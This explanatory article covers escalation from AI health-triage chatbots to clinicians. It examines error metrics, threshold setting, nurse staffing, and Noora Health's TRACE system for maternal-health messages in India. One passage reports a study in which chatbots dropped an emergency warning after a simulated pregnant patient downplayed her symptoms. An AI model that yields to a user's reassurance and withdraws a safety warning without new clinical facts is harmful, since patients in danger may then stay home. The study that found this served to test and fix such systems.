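# Human escalation in AI triage and health messaging chatbots: how handoffs to clinicians work and where they fail

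## What a handoff from software to a clinician is

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care and from whom. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and call-takers do it on ambulance lines. Software now does some of it too, increasingly through chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that read and write text. When a case is too serious for the software to handle alone, it has to move to someone with more clinical authority or to emergency care, and this move is called an escalation. The handoff is the whole process of escalation, from the first sign of danger in a message until the patient is with someone who can treat her.

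OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week ask the chatbot health questions. That count includes questions about lab results and exercise as well as symptoms. The Pew Research Center asked about uses closer to triage in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The people in that 15% are using chatbots for triage, even if the chatbots weren't built for it.

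### One message, five steps

Suppose a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant writes to a chatbot that her head hurts and her vision is blurred. The cause may be minor, but it may also be pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that usually starts after the twentieth week and can lead to seizures. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Pre-eclampsia* (2025) reports that it affects 3–8% of women who give birth, and attributes about 42,000 maternal deaths in 2023 to hypertensive disorders as a group. The US CDC's list *Urgent Maternal Warning Signs and Symptoms* gives a headache with blurred vision as a reason to seek care immediately. Finding out whether she has pre-eclampsia takes a blood pressure reading and a urine test, and a chatbot can't do either by text message, so she has to get to someone who can.

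For that to happen, the software must recognise the danger and route the message to the right place. A person must read it and act on it. Finally, the woman must reach care.

Recognition can fail outright if the software treats the message as a question about headaches. The software can also recognise the danger at first, then drop the warning later in the conversation. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots from services in Kenya, India and South Africa, using an LLM to play patients in conversations of up to ten exchanges. The chatbots raised the alarm in the early turns, but dropped it when the simulated patient played the symptom down without adding any new clinical fact. One simulated woman, 32 weeks pregnant, had noticed her baby moving less. When she remarked that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot replied that a couple of small movements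 "can be normal". The Kenyan service's chatbot maintained the escalation in 2 of 9 such scenarios before the developers reworked the system, and in all of them afterwards. The researchers wrote these patients to push back, so the results don't show how often real women get a chatbot to drop a warning. But real women do have reasons to play down their symptoms, including fear, the price of care and the loss of a day's work.

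If a case stays flagged, the software around the model has to send it somewhere. This is ordinary software routing, and Mittal and colleagues found several faults in the Kenyan system's version. A rule for closing finished sessions fired on any polite acknowledgement, so when one simulated patient replied politely to a warning about her blood pressure, the conversation ended with the concern still open. A request for clinician review sent the user back to the main menu. When a simulated user next wrote of "voices telling me to harm the baby", her message went to the menu and no human saw it. The criteria for the emergency route listed no pregnancy symptoms, although the model's instructions did. In a transcript, faults like these look just like bad judgement by the model, but rewording its instructions did not fix them.

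Next, somebody has to be there to read the message. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm. If a pregnancy service has a similar pattern and its nurses work office hours, many of its urgent messages wait until morning. The message's place in the queue also matters. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* describes how hospital patients wait longer when staff underrate their urgency, because others go ahead of them. In a message queue, an initial label that is slightly wrong can therefore add hours to the wait.

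A handoff can still fail after a nurse opens the message. The patient may not answer when the nurse calls back. The nurse may skim a summary that leaves out the blurred vision, or decide that the flag is another false alarm.

Even good advice does not ensure that a patient goes to a hospital. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites work by Judson and colleagues in which 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may not have needed to, or may have gone elsewhere, but the figure also includes people who were seriously ill and stayed at home. Patients who do reach a hospital may still not get the treatment they need. Magnesium sulfate injections cut the risk of seizures in pre-eclampsia by more than half, yet WHO describes their use as still limited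 in many low-resource settings.

Losses compound across the five steps. If each step keeps 90% of the urgent cases that reach it, only 59% of the original urgent cases end in treatment. Improving recognition alone from 90% to 99% raises that share to 65%.

### Counting the errors

Scores for triage software usually measure only the recognition step. Evaluators compare the software's ratings with a reference standard, the judgement or outcome treated as correct. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *MATRI* for a maternal-health chatbot in India. Experts wrote 150 patient profiles and assigned each an urgency level. The researchers then tested the system on 450 queries based on those profiles, 150 each in English, Hindi and Assamese.

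| | Software escalated | Software did not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed care that day or at once | 239 | 31 | 270 |
| Did not | 24 | 156 | 180 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true emergencies that the software flags, here 239 of 270, or 88.5%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged, 156 of 180, or 86.7%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies, 239 of 263, or 90.9%. The 31 missed emergencies are under-triage, which means the software rated them as less urgent than they were. The 24 false alarms are over-triage, or rating a case as too urgent. They also count as over-escalation because they would send someone to a human needlessly.

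Precision would probably be lower in a live service, because six in ten of the test queries were urgent, a far higher share than a live service is likely to see, and precision falls as emergencies get rarer. The table also counts some underrated emergencies as successes. Fourteen of the immediate emergencies among the 239 were rated as needing same-day care. If a woman with blurred vision needed immediate care and the chatbot told her to visit a clinic at some point that day, the table would count that as a success.

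Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. The 31 misses are 11.5% of the urgent queries but 6.9% of all queries, and either number could be called an under-triage rate. The *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* review found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. Its lowest under-triage figure may be partly due to a stricter definition that took harm into account.

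The reference standard is often just the opinion of some qualified people. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in which three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. The procedure was careful, but the cases were tidy vignettes, short descriptions written for testing, and real messages are messier. In *Script Gap* (2025), Khullar, Desai and colleagues had people label WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation as emergency, non-emergency or too vague to tell. When a sample of 200 was independently labelled again, the two sets of labels agreed 87.5% of the time. A tool that differed from the official answer on one message in eight could therefore be doing about as well as a second human.

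A later assessment by someone who has seen the patient is a firmer standard, when a service can get one. In *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, a study of an urban ambulance service, paramedics who had seen the patients judged most of the urgent dispatches non-urgent. According to the study, efforts to miss fewer emergencies can also add to workload and strain resources.

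People who use the software can also make errors by over-relying on it, which means following it when it is wrong or no longer checking it. Automation bias is the psychological tendency behind this over-reliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, where a clinician follows bad advice despite evidence against it, and omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. In a service that flags messages for nurses, omission is probably the bigger worry, because nobody may ever open an unflagged message.

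Expertise only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions would probably make a nurse reading messages less accurate too, but the size of the drop in this experiment is not a guide to how much.

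Under-reliance means ignoring the software when it is right. Over-triage makes this more likely, because a nurse whose last twenty flags were all false alarms has some reason to respond slowly to the next one.

### Where the clinician sits

Services differ in where they put a clinician along this path, and so in how much clinician time each conversation takes. The main designs follow.

- The software only tells the patient to seek care. No clinician spends any time on the conversation. The cost turns up later, at the clinics and emergency departments that receive the people it sends.
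- The software flags some messages for a nurse. Nurses spend time on each flag, false ones included, so the cost follows the number of flags and not the total traffic. An LLM need not make the decision to flag. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), it only extracts the symptoms from a message, and rules that clinicians can edit determine whether the case is an emergency.
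- An expert checks the software's answers, or supplies the ones it lacks. This takes some expert time per question. If the expert does it in spare moments, hours later, that suits a question about diet much better than one about blurred vision.
- A clinician approves each draft before it goes out. Someone still reads every message, so the most that the software can save is writing time, and a poor draft can cancel the saving.
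- A physician watches the conversation live and can step in. This takes a physician's attention for as long as the conversation lasts, which makes it a safeguard for trials more than a way to run a large service.
- The software advises a health worker, who decides. The worker is already with the patient, so the extra cost is the time it takes to read the advice and weigh it.

An advice-only chatbot removes three of the five steps: routing the woman's message, reading it and acting on it. Those steps can no longer fail, but nobody will notice if she reads the advice and goes to bed instead of following it.

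### Where clinicians are few

In a service with only a few nurses, every false alarm takes up time they could spend on real emergencies. The software's threshold for flagging a case should therefore depend on staffing as well as medical risk.

The phone may not be the patient's. Hussain (2026) reports in *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* that 28% of the women who use mobile internet in Pakistan do so on someone else's device. A nurse who calls back may reach a husband or a mother-in-law, and a woman may be unwilling to describe bleeding in a chat that her family can read. Shared phones can also confuse the software. Mittal and colleagues discovered this by accident when they ran a series of simulated patients from a single WhatsApp contact, and the chatbot carried over its memory of the previous patient and addressed a farmer as a new mother. Two women who share a household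 phone could trigger the same fault. Many other women are out of reach because they don't use mobile internet. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, puts their number at 810 million in low- and middle-income countries in *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026).

Language also causes triage errors. People mix languages within a message and type in whatever script is handy. In the data of Khullar and colleagues, 83% of the Hindi messages were in Roman letters, and triage scores were up to 24 points lower for Roman-letter messages than for those in the native script, depending on the model and the language. Averaged over the four best models, all from 2025 or earlier, sensitivity to emergencies was similar in both scripts, at 66.8% in native and 65.4% in Roman. Roman script had a larger effect on non-emergencies. The share that the models wrongly called emergencies rose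 from 3.8% to 7.4%, and the share they called too vague to judge rose from 12.8% to 25.2%. Judging by these numbers, Roman script mostly adds work for whoever handles the doubtful messages. The more basic problem is that the models missed about a third of the emergencies in either script.

Distance and cost matter most at the last step. Since the 1990s, researchers on maternal deaths have used Thaddeus and Maine's "three delays" model. *Community perspectives on access to maternal health services during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study from rural western Kenya, describes these as delays in deciding to seek care, in reaching a facility, and in receiving care once there. A chatbot's warning mainly affects the decision to seek care, and only in part. *Nurse-led prehospital obstetric care through the lens of the Three Delays Model* lists lack of awareness of risk as one cause of late decisions,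 alongside distance, the price of services, low income and a woman's lack of autonomy, which a warning does not change.

A handoff also doesn't make a clinician easier to reach or afford. *Delay in reaching health facilities for emergency obstetric care and associated factors* found that 38.1% of mothers in the Bale zones of Ethiopia were late in reaching emergency obstetric care, and suggests poor roads, too few ambulances and low incomes as likely reasons. Cost is a barrier in rich countries too. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 19% of Americans who use AI for health information gave the expense of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so. If a chatbot tells them to see a doctor, they may not be able to afford the visit.

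## How an escalation threshold is set

A service that flags messages for nurses has to decide how likely an emergency must be before a nurse sees the message. If it flags only near-certain emergencies, it will miss people like a pregnant woman with a headache and blurred vision, but if it flags every headache, nurses will spend their day reviewing them.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

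Suppose the software puts the probability that a message is an emergency at p. If the service doesn't escalate the message, the expected harm is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the harm of missing an emergency. If it does escalate, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the harm of a needless escalation, such as the nurse's lost time and the patient's fright. Escalating does less harm when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

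p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed emergency is relative to a needless escalation. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold for treatment, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. A service that flags only messages with more than a 50% chance of being emergencies implicitly treats a miss and a needless escalation as equally bad.

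Pauker and Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975, using it for treatment decisions. *The threshold model revisited* describes their threshold as the probability at which a doctor or patient is indifferent between treating and not treating. A study from rural Burkina Faso, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test*, extends the idea to other decisions, including whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care.

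C_miss should include only the harm that catching the case would have prevented. It is easy to overstate, because some patients come to harm even when a service catches their emergency. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through a case of suspected ovarian cancer. It puts the harm of an undetected cancer at 95 and that of a detected one at 15, so C_miss is 80. It puts the harm of needless surgery at 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. By the same logic, an emergency that the nearest hospital can't treat has a smaller C_miss and a higher threshold.

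The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about two in a hundred messages rated at 2% are emergencies. The ovarian cancer model separates patients unusually well, but the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report imply that roughly six in ten patients with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer. If triage software underestimated risk in the same way near a 2% cut-off, it would miss messages it should flag.

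Somebody also has to put numbers on the harms. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes clinicians doing this by intuition. They may treat malaria when it is fairly unlikely, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Wynants and colleagues note that clinicians and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that reliable data on harms rarely exist. They suggest asking how many false positives a person would accept to find one true case, and testing the model across the range of answers. Someone who would accept 16 needless operations to find one cancer has a threshold of 6%, and a more cautious person might go as low as 1%.

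The formula also assumes that a nurse is free whenever a flag arrives. In a service with few clinicians, this assumption will probably fail first.

### Fifty thousand messages a month

A hypothetical service receives 50,000 messages a month, of which 2,500 (5%) are emergencies. Its software can run at either of two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 95% |
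| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| Emergencies caught | 2,025 | 2,375 |
| Emergencies missed | 475 | 125 |
| False alarms | 4,750 | 11,875 |
| Total flags | 6,775 | 14,250 |
| Nurse hours, at five minutes a flag | 565 | 1,188 |

The lower threshold catches 350 more emergencies and produces 7,125 more false alarms, about 20 for each extra catch. It is therefore better if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if a miss is only 10 times as bad. At the lower threshold, nurses also open five false alarms for each real emergency, compared with a little over two at the higher one, which makes under-reliance more likely.

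If each nurse can spend 120 hours a month on flags, the higher threshold requires about five nurses and the lower one about ten. Suppose the service can afford only one nurse on duty at a time, day and night. At five minutes a flag, that nurse can clear 288 flags a day. The higher threshold produces about 226 a day. Some still wait because flags arrive unevenly, and a standard queueing formula for random arrivals puts the average wait at about 18 minutes. The lower threshold produces 475 a day, so the backlog grows by 187 flags a day. After a week, a newly flagged message joins a queue that will take four and a half days to clear.

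Adding a second nurse to every shift would cut the average wait at the lower threshold to about 11 minutes. At the higher threshold, the average wait with two nurses would be under one minute. Real waits would probably be longer at busy times, because messages bunch together more than the formula allows for.

So a lower threshold can slow care for people with real emergencies. The software catches 350 more of them, but the 2,025 it would have caught anyway now wait behind thousands of extra false alarms. Nurses can reduce these delays by opening messages in order of estimated risk instead of arrival, if the software ranks them well.

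C_false rises as the queue grows, because each false alarm delays everyone behind it. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about health systems with long waiting lists. If a crowded queue makes a false alarm five times as harmful, a miss goes from being 50 times as bad as a false alarm to 10 times as bad, and the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. A short-staffed service that follows the rule will therefore deliberately leave more emergencies unflagged. It can avoid some of this by using two thresholds. An automatic message telling the patient to go to hospital takes no nurse time, so it can be sent at a lower probability than a request for a nurse to call.

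The threshold also affects the later steps of the handoff. Suppose that at the higher threshold the system routes 98% of flagged emergencies correctly, nurses read 95% of those in time and act properly on 90% of what they read, and 60% of those patients then reach care. Multiplying these rates by the 81% sensitivity that an evaluator would report for the software gives 0.81 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 41%. About 1,020 of the 2,500 people with emergencies would get care.

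With the lower threshold and nothing else changed, the share of people who reach care rises to 48%. But if the longer queue cuts the share of flags that nurses read in time from 95% to 75%, only 38% of people reach care, which is fewer than with the higher threshold. The lower threshold gets more people into care only if nurses read more than 81% of flags in time.

### Building the threshold into software

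The most direct method is a probability cut-off. The service can adjust it by changing one number, and can see in advance how each setting would affect misses and false alarms. The method depends on the software producing a meaningful probability.

A list of danger signs can set an escalation threshold without estimating a probability. American ambulance crews use one such list, the *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), to decide who needs a specialised trauma centre. One sign on it is a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure. In pooled studies, measures of this type picked up 37% of seriously injured patients and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. Many of the signs are similarly specific but insensitive, and the guideline gains sensitivity by combining them. If three signs were each as good as this one and independent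 of each other, a crew that acted on any of them would catch 75% of serious injuries and wrongly flag 39% of the other patients. Adding a sign to the list therefore lowers the threshold for escalation.

A 2024 review for Ireland's Health Research Board by Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*, describes a telephone service for people with suspected COVID-19 that added loss of taste and smell to its list of symptoms. In that phase, its sensitivity for later death or organ failure needing support was 85.7%, compared with 74.2% for the study as a whole, while false positives rose from 38.5% to 48.5%. The phases covered different periods, so the longer list may not be the only cause.

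Rules can be more selective when they use combinations of symptoms. A patient with only a headache might get advice, while a patient with a headache and blurred vision after the twentieth week of pregnancy is sent to a nurse. Noora Health's rule engine in India works this way. Clinicians can read and debate these rules, which they can't do with a model's internal workings, but the rules cover only combinations that somebody thought of. Each rule also has an implicit probability, which is the share of matching patients who turn out to have an emergency. A service that follows up its patients can calculate that share and compare it with the threshold it meant to use.

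All of these methods struggle with a message like "my head hurts". A third label, for too little information, lets the software ask a question before it decides. Suppose 1% of such messages come from women with an emergency, which is below a 2% threshold. The software asks about vision, and one woman in 20 answers that hers is blurred. If 10% of those women have an emergency and 0.5% of the rest do, only the women with blurred vision should now be sent to a nurse. A question is worth asking when the answer could move the message across the threshold. The service also needs a rule for women who don't reply, because they may feel better or may be having a seizure.

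The formula assumes two patient states and two actions, a simplification that *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* spells out. Scales with more levels need more thresholds, each with its own pair of harms. The four-level scale that researchers used to test ChatGPT Health has three thresholds.

### How little of the evidence concerns thresholds

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology, most of them in emergency departments, but could pool the results of only four. Those four tested models that predict which adults in an emergency department will deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled area under the curve (AUC) was 0.874, which means that if one patient went on to need critical care and another didn't, the model would rank the first as riskier about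 87% of the time. Conventional triage in the same studies had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797.

A good AUC is useful for sorting a queue, but a service can't use it alone to choose a threshold or to estimate how many emergencies will fall below it. The service also needs sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, and most of the studies didn't report both. Many also reported calibration poorly. Ashour and colleagues checked 14 prediction-model studies for bias and rated one as low risk. The four pooled studies date from 2018 to 2021 and concern patients already at a hospital, where staff can measure blood pressure, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

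The review also estimates 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 more false alarms. The researchers calculated these numbers from reported sensitivities and specificities rather than counting actual cases, and assumed how common critical illness was where a study didn't report it. The symptom checkers in the review, which patients use themselves, are closer to chatbots. Where studies of them reported results at a threshold, sensitivity to urgent conditions was above 90%, but specificity was lower and over-triage more common.

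*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, which the health technology company Verily published in August 2026, comes closer to what a service needs. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues tested a fixed version of Verily's LLM-based symptom assistant on 772 synthetic cases. A second program played the patient and gave details only when the assistant asked, because the facts that make a case urgent may not be in the first message. Panels of physicians who could not see the assistant's answers rated each case as urgent, non-urgent or suitable for self-care. The most common rating became the reference standard, and ties generally went to the more urgent level.

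The researchers set a separate limit for each type of error before the analysis. The assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%, against a limit of 5%) and 56 of 305 non-urgent cases (18.4%, against 15%). It over-triaged 40 of 364 cases (11.0%, against 30%). The assistant met a limit only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below it, which was true only for over-triage. A single accuracy score would have hidden this difference. Because over-triage was well below its limit, the developers could try making the assistant more cautious, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses.

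Whether that would help depends on which cases it missed. It missed only three of the 312 urgent cases on which every physician agreed, but 25 of the 94 (about 27%) on which the physicians were divided. Some of those 25 may not be errors, and others may be the unclear presentations that a triage tool most needs to catch. A panel's vote can't show which are which, and synthetic patients have no later outcome to check.

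Live results could well be worse. Each synthetic patient came with a detailed medical history, including a doctor's visit in the past year, and the simulator's answers matched the facts of the case, whereas real patients forget things and contradict themselves.

### Targets borrowed from trauma care

Patwardhan and colleagues took the 5% limit for their chatbot partly from Burns and colleagues, who had taken it from trauma surgery because they found little other guidance for telephone lines. The limit was originally meant for ambulance crews at road accidents. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no authoritative consensus on acceptable error rates for tools like theirs.

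Even in trauma care, sources differ on the acceptable rates of under-triage and over-triage. Newgard and colleagues give targets of at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage, but cite a systematic review that found under-triage of 14% to 34% in practice. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* cites a Dutch limit of 10% for under-triage, and reports that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets either under-triage limit while keeping over-triage acceptable. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* quotes a 50% ceiling for over-triage. A standard in the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) lists both rates among the things a trauma centre should audit, but sets no number for either.

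Definitions of under-triage also vary, which matters more for chatbots than for ambulances. Newgard and colleagues define it as the share of seriously injured patients whom ambulance crews miss. According to *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*, a study from Stockholm, the American College of Surgeons instead divides the number of missed patients by all patients who did not trigger the highest level of response. In another Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, the 47 missed patients were 28.8% of the severely injured but 11.2% of those who did not trigger the highest level of response.

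Where emergencies are rare, the gap becomes enormous. These are the results for the invented service with 50,000 messages.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Trauma target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses as a share of emergencies | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Misses as a share of unflagged messages | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| False alarms as a share of non-emergencies | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| False alarms as a share of flags | 70% | 83% | 35% |

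If the score is calculated as a share of unflagged messages, software that never flagged anything would score exactly 5%, because 5% of the messages are emergencies. A service therefore learns almost nothing from a developer's claim to meet the 5% target unless it knows which denominator the developer used.

Telephone triage has the same problem. Burns and colleagues report on NHS 111, England's urgent-care phone line, in one region. Among callers the line did not send to an emergency department or an ambulance, 4.2% were in hospital within three days. By a looser measure, 9.6% went to an emergency department within two days with a problem that staff did not class as non-urgent. The service passes the 5% test on the first measure and fails it on the second, and both measures leave out callers it sent to emergency care. Studies that started from the final diagnosis found much higher miss rates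 for out-of-hours primary care lines, which missed 26.5% of strokes and transient ischaemic attacks (brief, stroke-like episodes) and 21.5% of acute coronary syndromes, which include heart attacks. Burns and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as very low, but it suggests that people on telephones miss many emergencies too, so a chatbot that missed one in ten would not necessarily be worse than the phone line it replaced.

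A 5% limit on missed emergencies may be too strict for a chatbot in one respect, since a chatbot can't examine the patient as an ambulance crew can. It is too lenient in another, because a patient may stay at home if a chatbot underrates a symptom, whereas a patient whose injury a crew underrates still goes to a hospital, though a less specialised one.

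## Noora Health in India: flagging emergencies for nurses on WhatsApp

Noora Health, a non-profit, trains hospital staff in India to teach families how to look after a new mother or a newborn. Once home, the families can send questions to its WhatsApp service. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* reports that the service receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. Nurses answer the routine queries and refer emergencies for immediate in-person care. Software labels each message as an emergency or a non-emergency to help the nurses find the urgent ones.

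The nurses handle every message, flagged or not, so a flag mostly changes the order of their work. A false alarm takes up less nurse time than in the invented service, but it still delays other people's messages, and if the nurse accepts it, a family travels to a crowded public hospital unnecessarily.

Noora Health has few staff for this volume of messages. Stanford Impact Labs' *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging* describes a support team of 20 people who handle about 10,000 messages a day, of all kinds, from India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. Even if nobody takes a day off, that is 500 messages each, or about one a minute over an eight-hour shift. Noora Health's project documentation lists live support from 7am to 9pm, six days a week, which is half of the week. If those hours still apply, a woman who writes just after closing time on the last working evening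 waits 34 hours for a nurse, with no help from the software, which sends nothing to patients. Noora Health's *Mobile Care Companion Platform* (2025), an entry for a competition at MIT, describes plans for a tenfold expansion by 2028, so the workload will probably grow.

### A flat list of danger signs

Noora's first triage system was an LLM with a list of danger signs in its instructions. It classified each message as an emergency or not and wrote out its reasons. The Agency Fund, which supports the work and employs one of its developers, says on its *Noora Health* page that such sorting is meant to free clinical staff for the most pressing cases. Nurses could override the system's labels, and Noora counted the overrides to track false alarms and missed emergencies.

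The developers tuned this system to miss as few emergencies as possible. It helped nurses find real emergencies faster, but at Noora's message volume the false alarms became a problem. They were also hard to fix. Somebody had to read the LLM's reasoning for each mistake to learn why the system had made it. Any change to the instructions could make the system worse at something else, so the team had to rerun a full evaluation before each change.

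The list also left out most of what Noora's clinicians knew. For example, a fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually isn't in an older child. Clinicians take factors like age into account using a decision tree they learned in training and practice, but nobody had written the tree down for the LLM, so it had to fill the gaps with its own criteria for an emergency.

### How TRACE reaches a decision

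In June 2026, Noora replaced the first system with TRACE, which uses an LLM to work out what a message says and fixed rules to decide whether it describes an emergency. TRACE first uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate the message into English. An LLM then picks out the symptoms, using a vocabulary that Noora's clinicians wrote. The vocabulary links 745 ways patients describe their problems to 184 standard symptoms. For instance, "fits" and the Hindi "jhatkay" both map to seizure. The LLM also notes any context in the message, such as the month of pregnancy or the baby's age.

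Ordinary software then applies the clinicians' rules, which initially numbered 231. For 141 of them, one symptom is enough. A seizure, for example, is an emergency for any patient. The other 90 need a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency if the woman also has a fever, and leg pain is an emergency if the leg is also swollen and red, which can mean a blood clot. Noora enrolls patients in eight care categories, such as antenatal care or high-risk pregnancy, and most rules apply to only one category.

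Suppose a woman in antenatal care writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby is not moving". TRACE translates the message, and the LLM extracts the symptom "reduced fetal movement". She doesn't say how far along she is, so the software checks her profile for her trimester. The rule labels the message an emergency if she is in her second or third trimester, and a non-emergency if she is in her first, when women can't normally feel a baby move yet.

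TRACE can apply the wrong rule if the due date in the woman's profile is missing or wrong and her message gives no other clue. It can't ask her how many months pregnant she is, as a nurse would. It also judges each message separately. If a woman reports a headache in one message and blurred vision in the next, a rule that needs both symptoms would probably not apply to either message.

Noora's team also considered training a model on its labelled messages. They decided against it because the clinical policy would then be encoded in the model's weights, where clinicians could not read or edit it.

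### The test on 427 messages

The team collected 769 real messages in seven languages, of which 251 were emergencies. They used 342 messages to refine the instructions and kept the other 427, including 147 emergencies, for the final test. To find out which change mattered, they compared four systems that used the same LLM and translations. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

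| System | Emergencies missed (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: LLM decides from a list of danger signs | 64 | 44 | 0.565 (0.483–0.646) | 0.654 (0.586–0.724) |
| LLM decides from the written rules | 24 | 87 | 0.837 (0.776–0.891) | 0.586 (0.541–0.633) |
| TRACE without context from the message | 28 | 71 | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.626 (0.577–0.679) |
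| TRACE | 28 | 73 | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.620 (0.571–0.672) |

The written rules account for the improvement. When the team gave the original LLM the rules in place of the list, recall rose from 0.565 to 0.837. Moving the decision from the LLM to separate software made no measurable difference. TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than the LLM with the rules and raised 14 fewer false alarms, differences small enough to be chance. A service that can't build a rule engine could get most of the benefit by having its clinicians write down how they decide and giving those rules to the LLM.

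Reading context from the message made no measurable difference either. Some rules, such as the one on fetal movement, depend on the trimester, but the software can often get that from the patient's profile. The trimester may also have mattered for only a few of the 427 messages.

TRACE raised more false alarms than the original system on this test (73 against 44), although false alarms were a large part of the reason for building it. It also caught 36 more emergencies, so the trade is worthwhile even if missing an emergency is no worse than raising a false alarm. But Noora's nurses were complaining about the original system, which flagged 30% of these test messages, and TRACE flagged 45%.

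Results also varied between groups of patients. TRACE caught 91% of emergencies among women with high-risk pregnancies, compared with 76% among women in routine antenatal care. Almost half of its flags for women who had recently given birth were false alarms. Recall ranged from 73% in Punjabi to 87% in Telugu, but there were only 11 Punjabi emergencies and 23 Telugu ones, too few to compare the languages reliably.

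Two of Noora's clinicians independently labelled every message, and the senior clinician's label was final where they differed. They agreed on 83% of the messages. Given how often they used the emergency label, chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.626. TRACE matched the final label on about 76% of the test messages, not far behind the second clinician. The original system matched it on about 75%, because it missed more emergencies than TRACE but made up for most of them with fewer false alarms.

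Noora's clinical team wrote the rules, and its clinicians labelled the messages using the same internal protocol. Some of the gain in recall therefore comes from telling the LLM what Noora counts as an emergency. The gain is useful to Noora, which wants its protocol followed, but it is weaker evidence that TRACE finds more women in danger, because nobody checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

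### Finding the cause of a mistake

The split design provides a way to trace each error to one step. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* gives four examples from the messages the team used during development.

| Message | Error | Cause | Remedy and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman's blood pressure has risen to 167 | Missed emergency | The LLM extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk | Clinicians extend the rule to all pregnancies |
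| The date of the operation has passed and nine months are over | Missed emergency | The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy | Clinicians add a symptom and a rule |
| In the fifth month, what should one do if the baby's lungs are swollen? | False alarm | The LLM took a hypothetical question about the baby as breathing difficulty in the mother | Engineers limit extraction to symptoms that the patient reports |
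| Bleeding has not stopped a month after a caesarean | False alarm | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding after birth | Clinicians narrow the rule |

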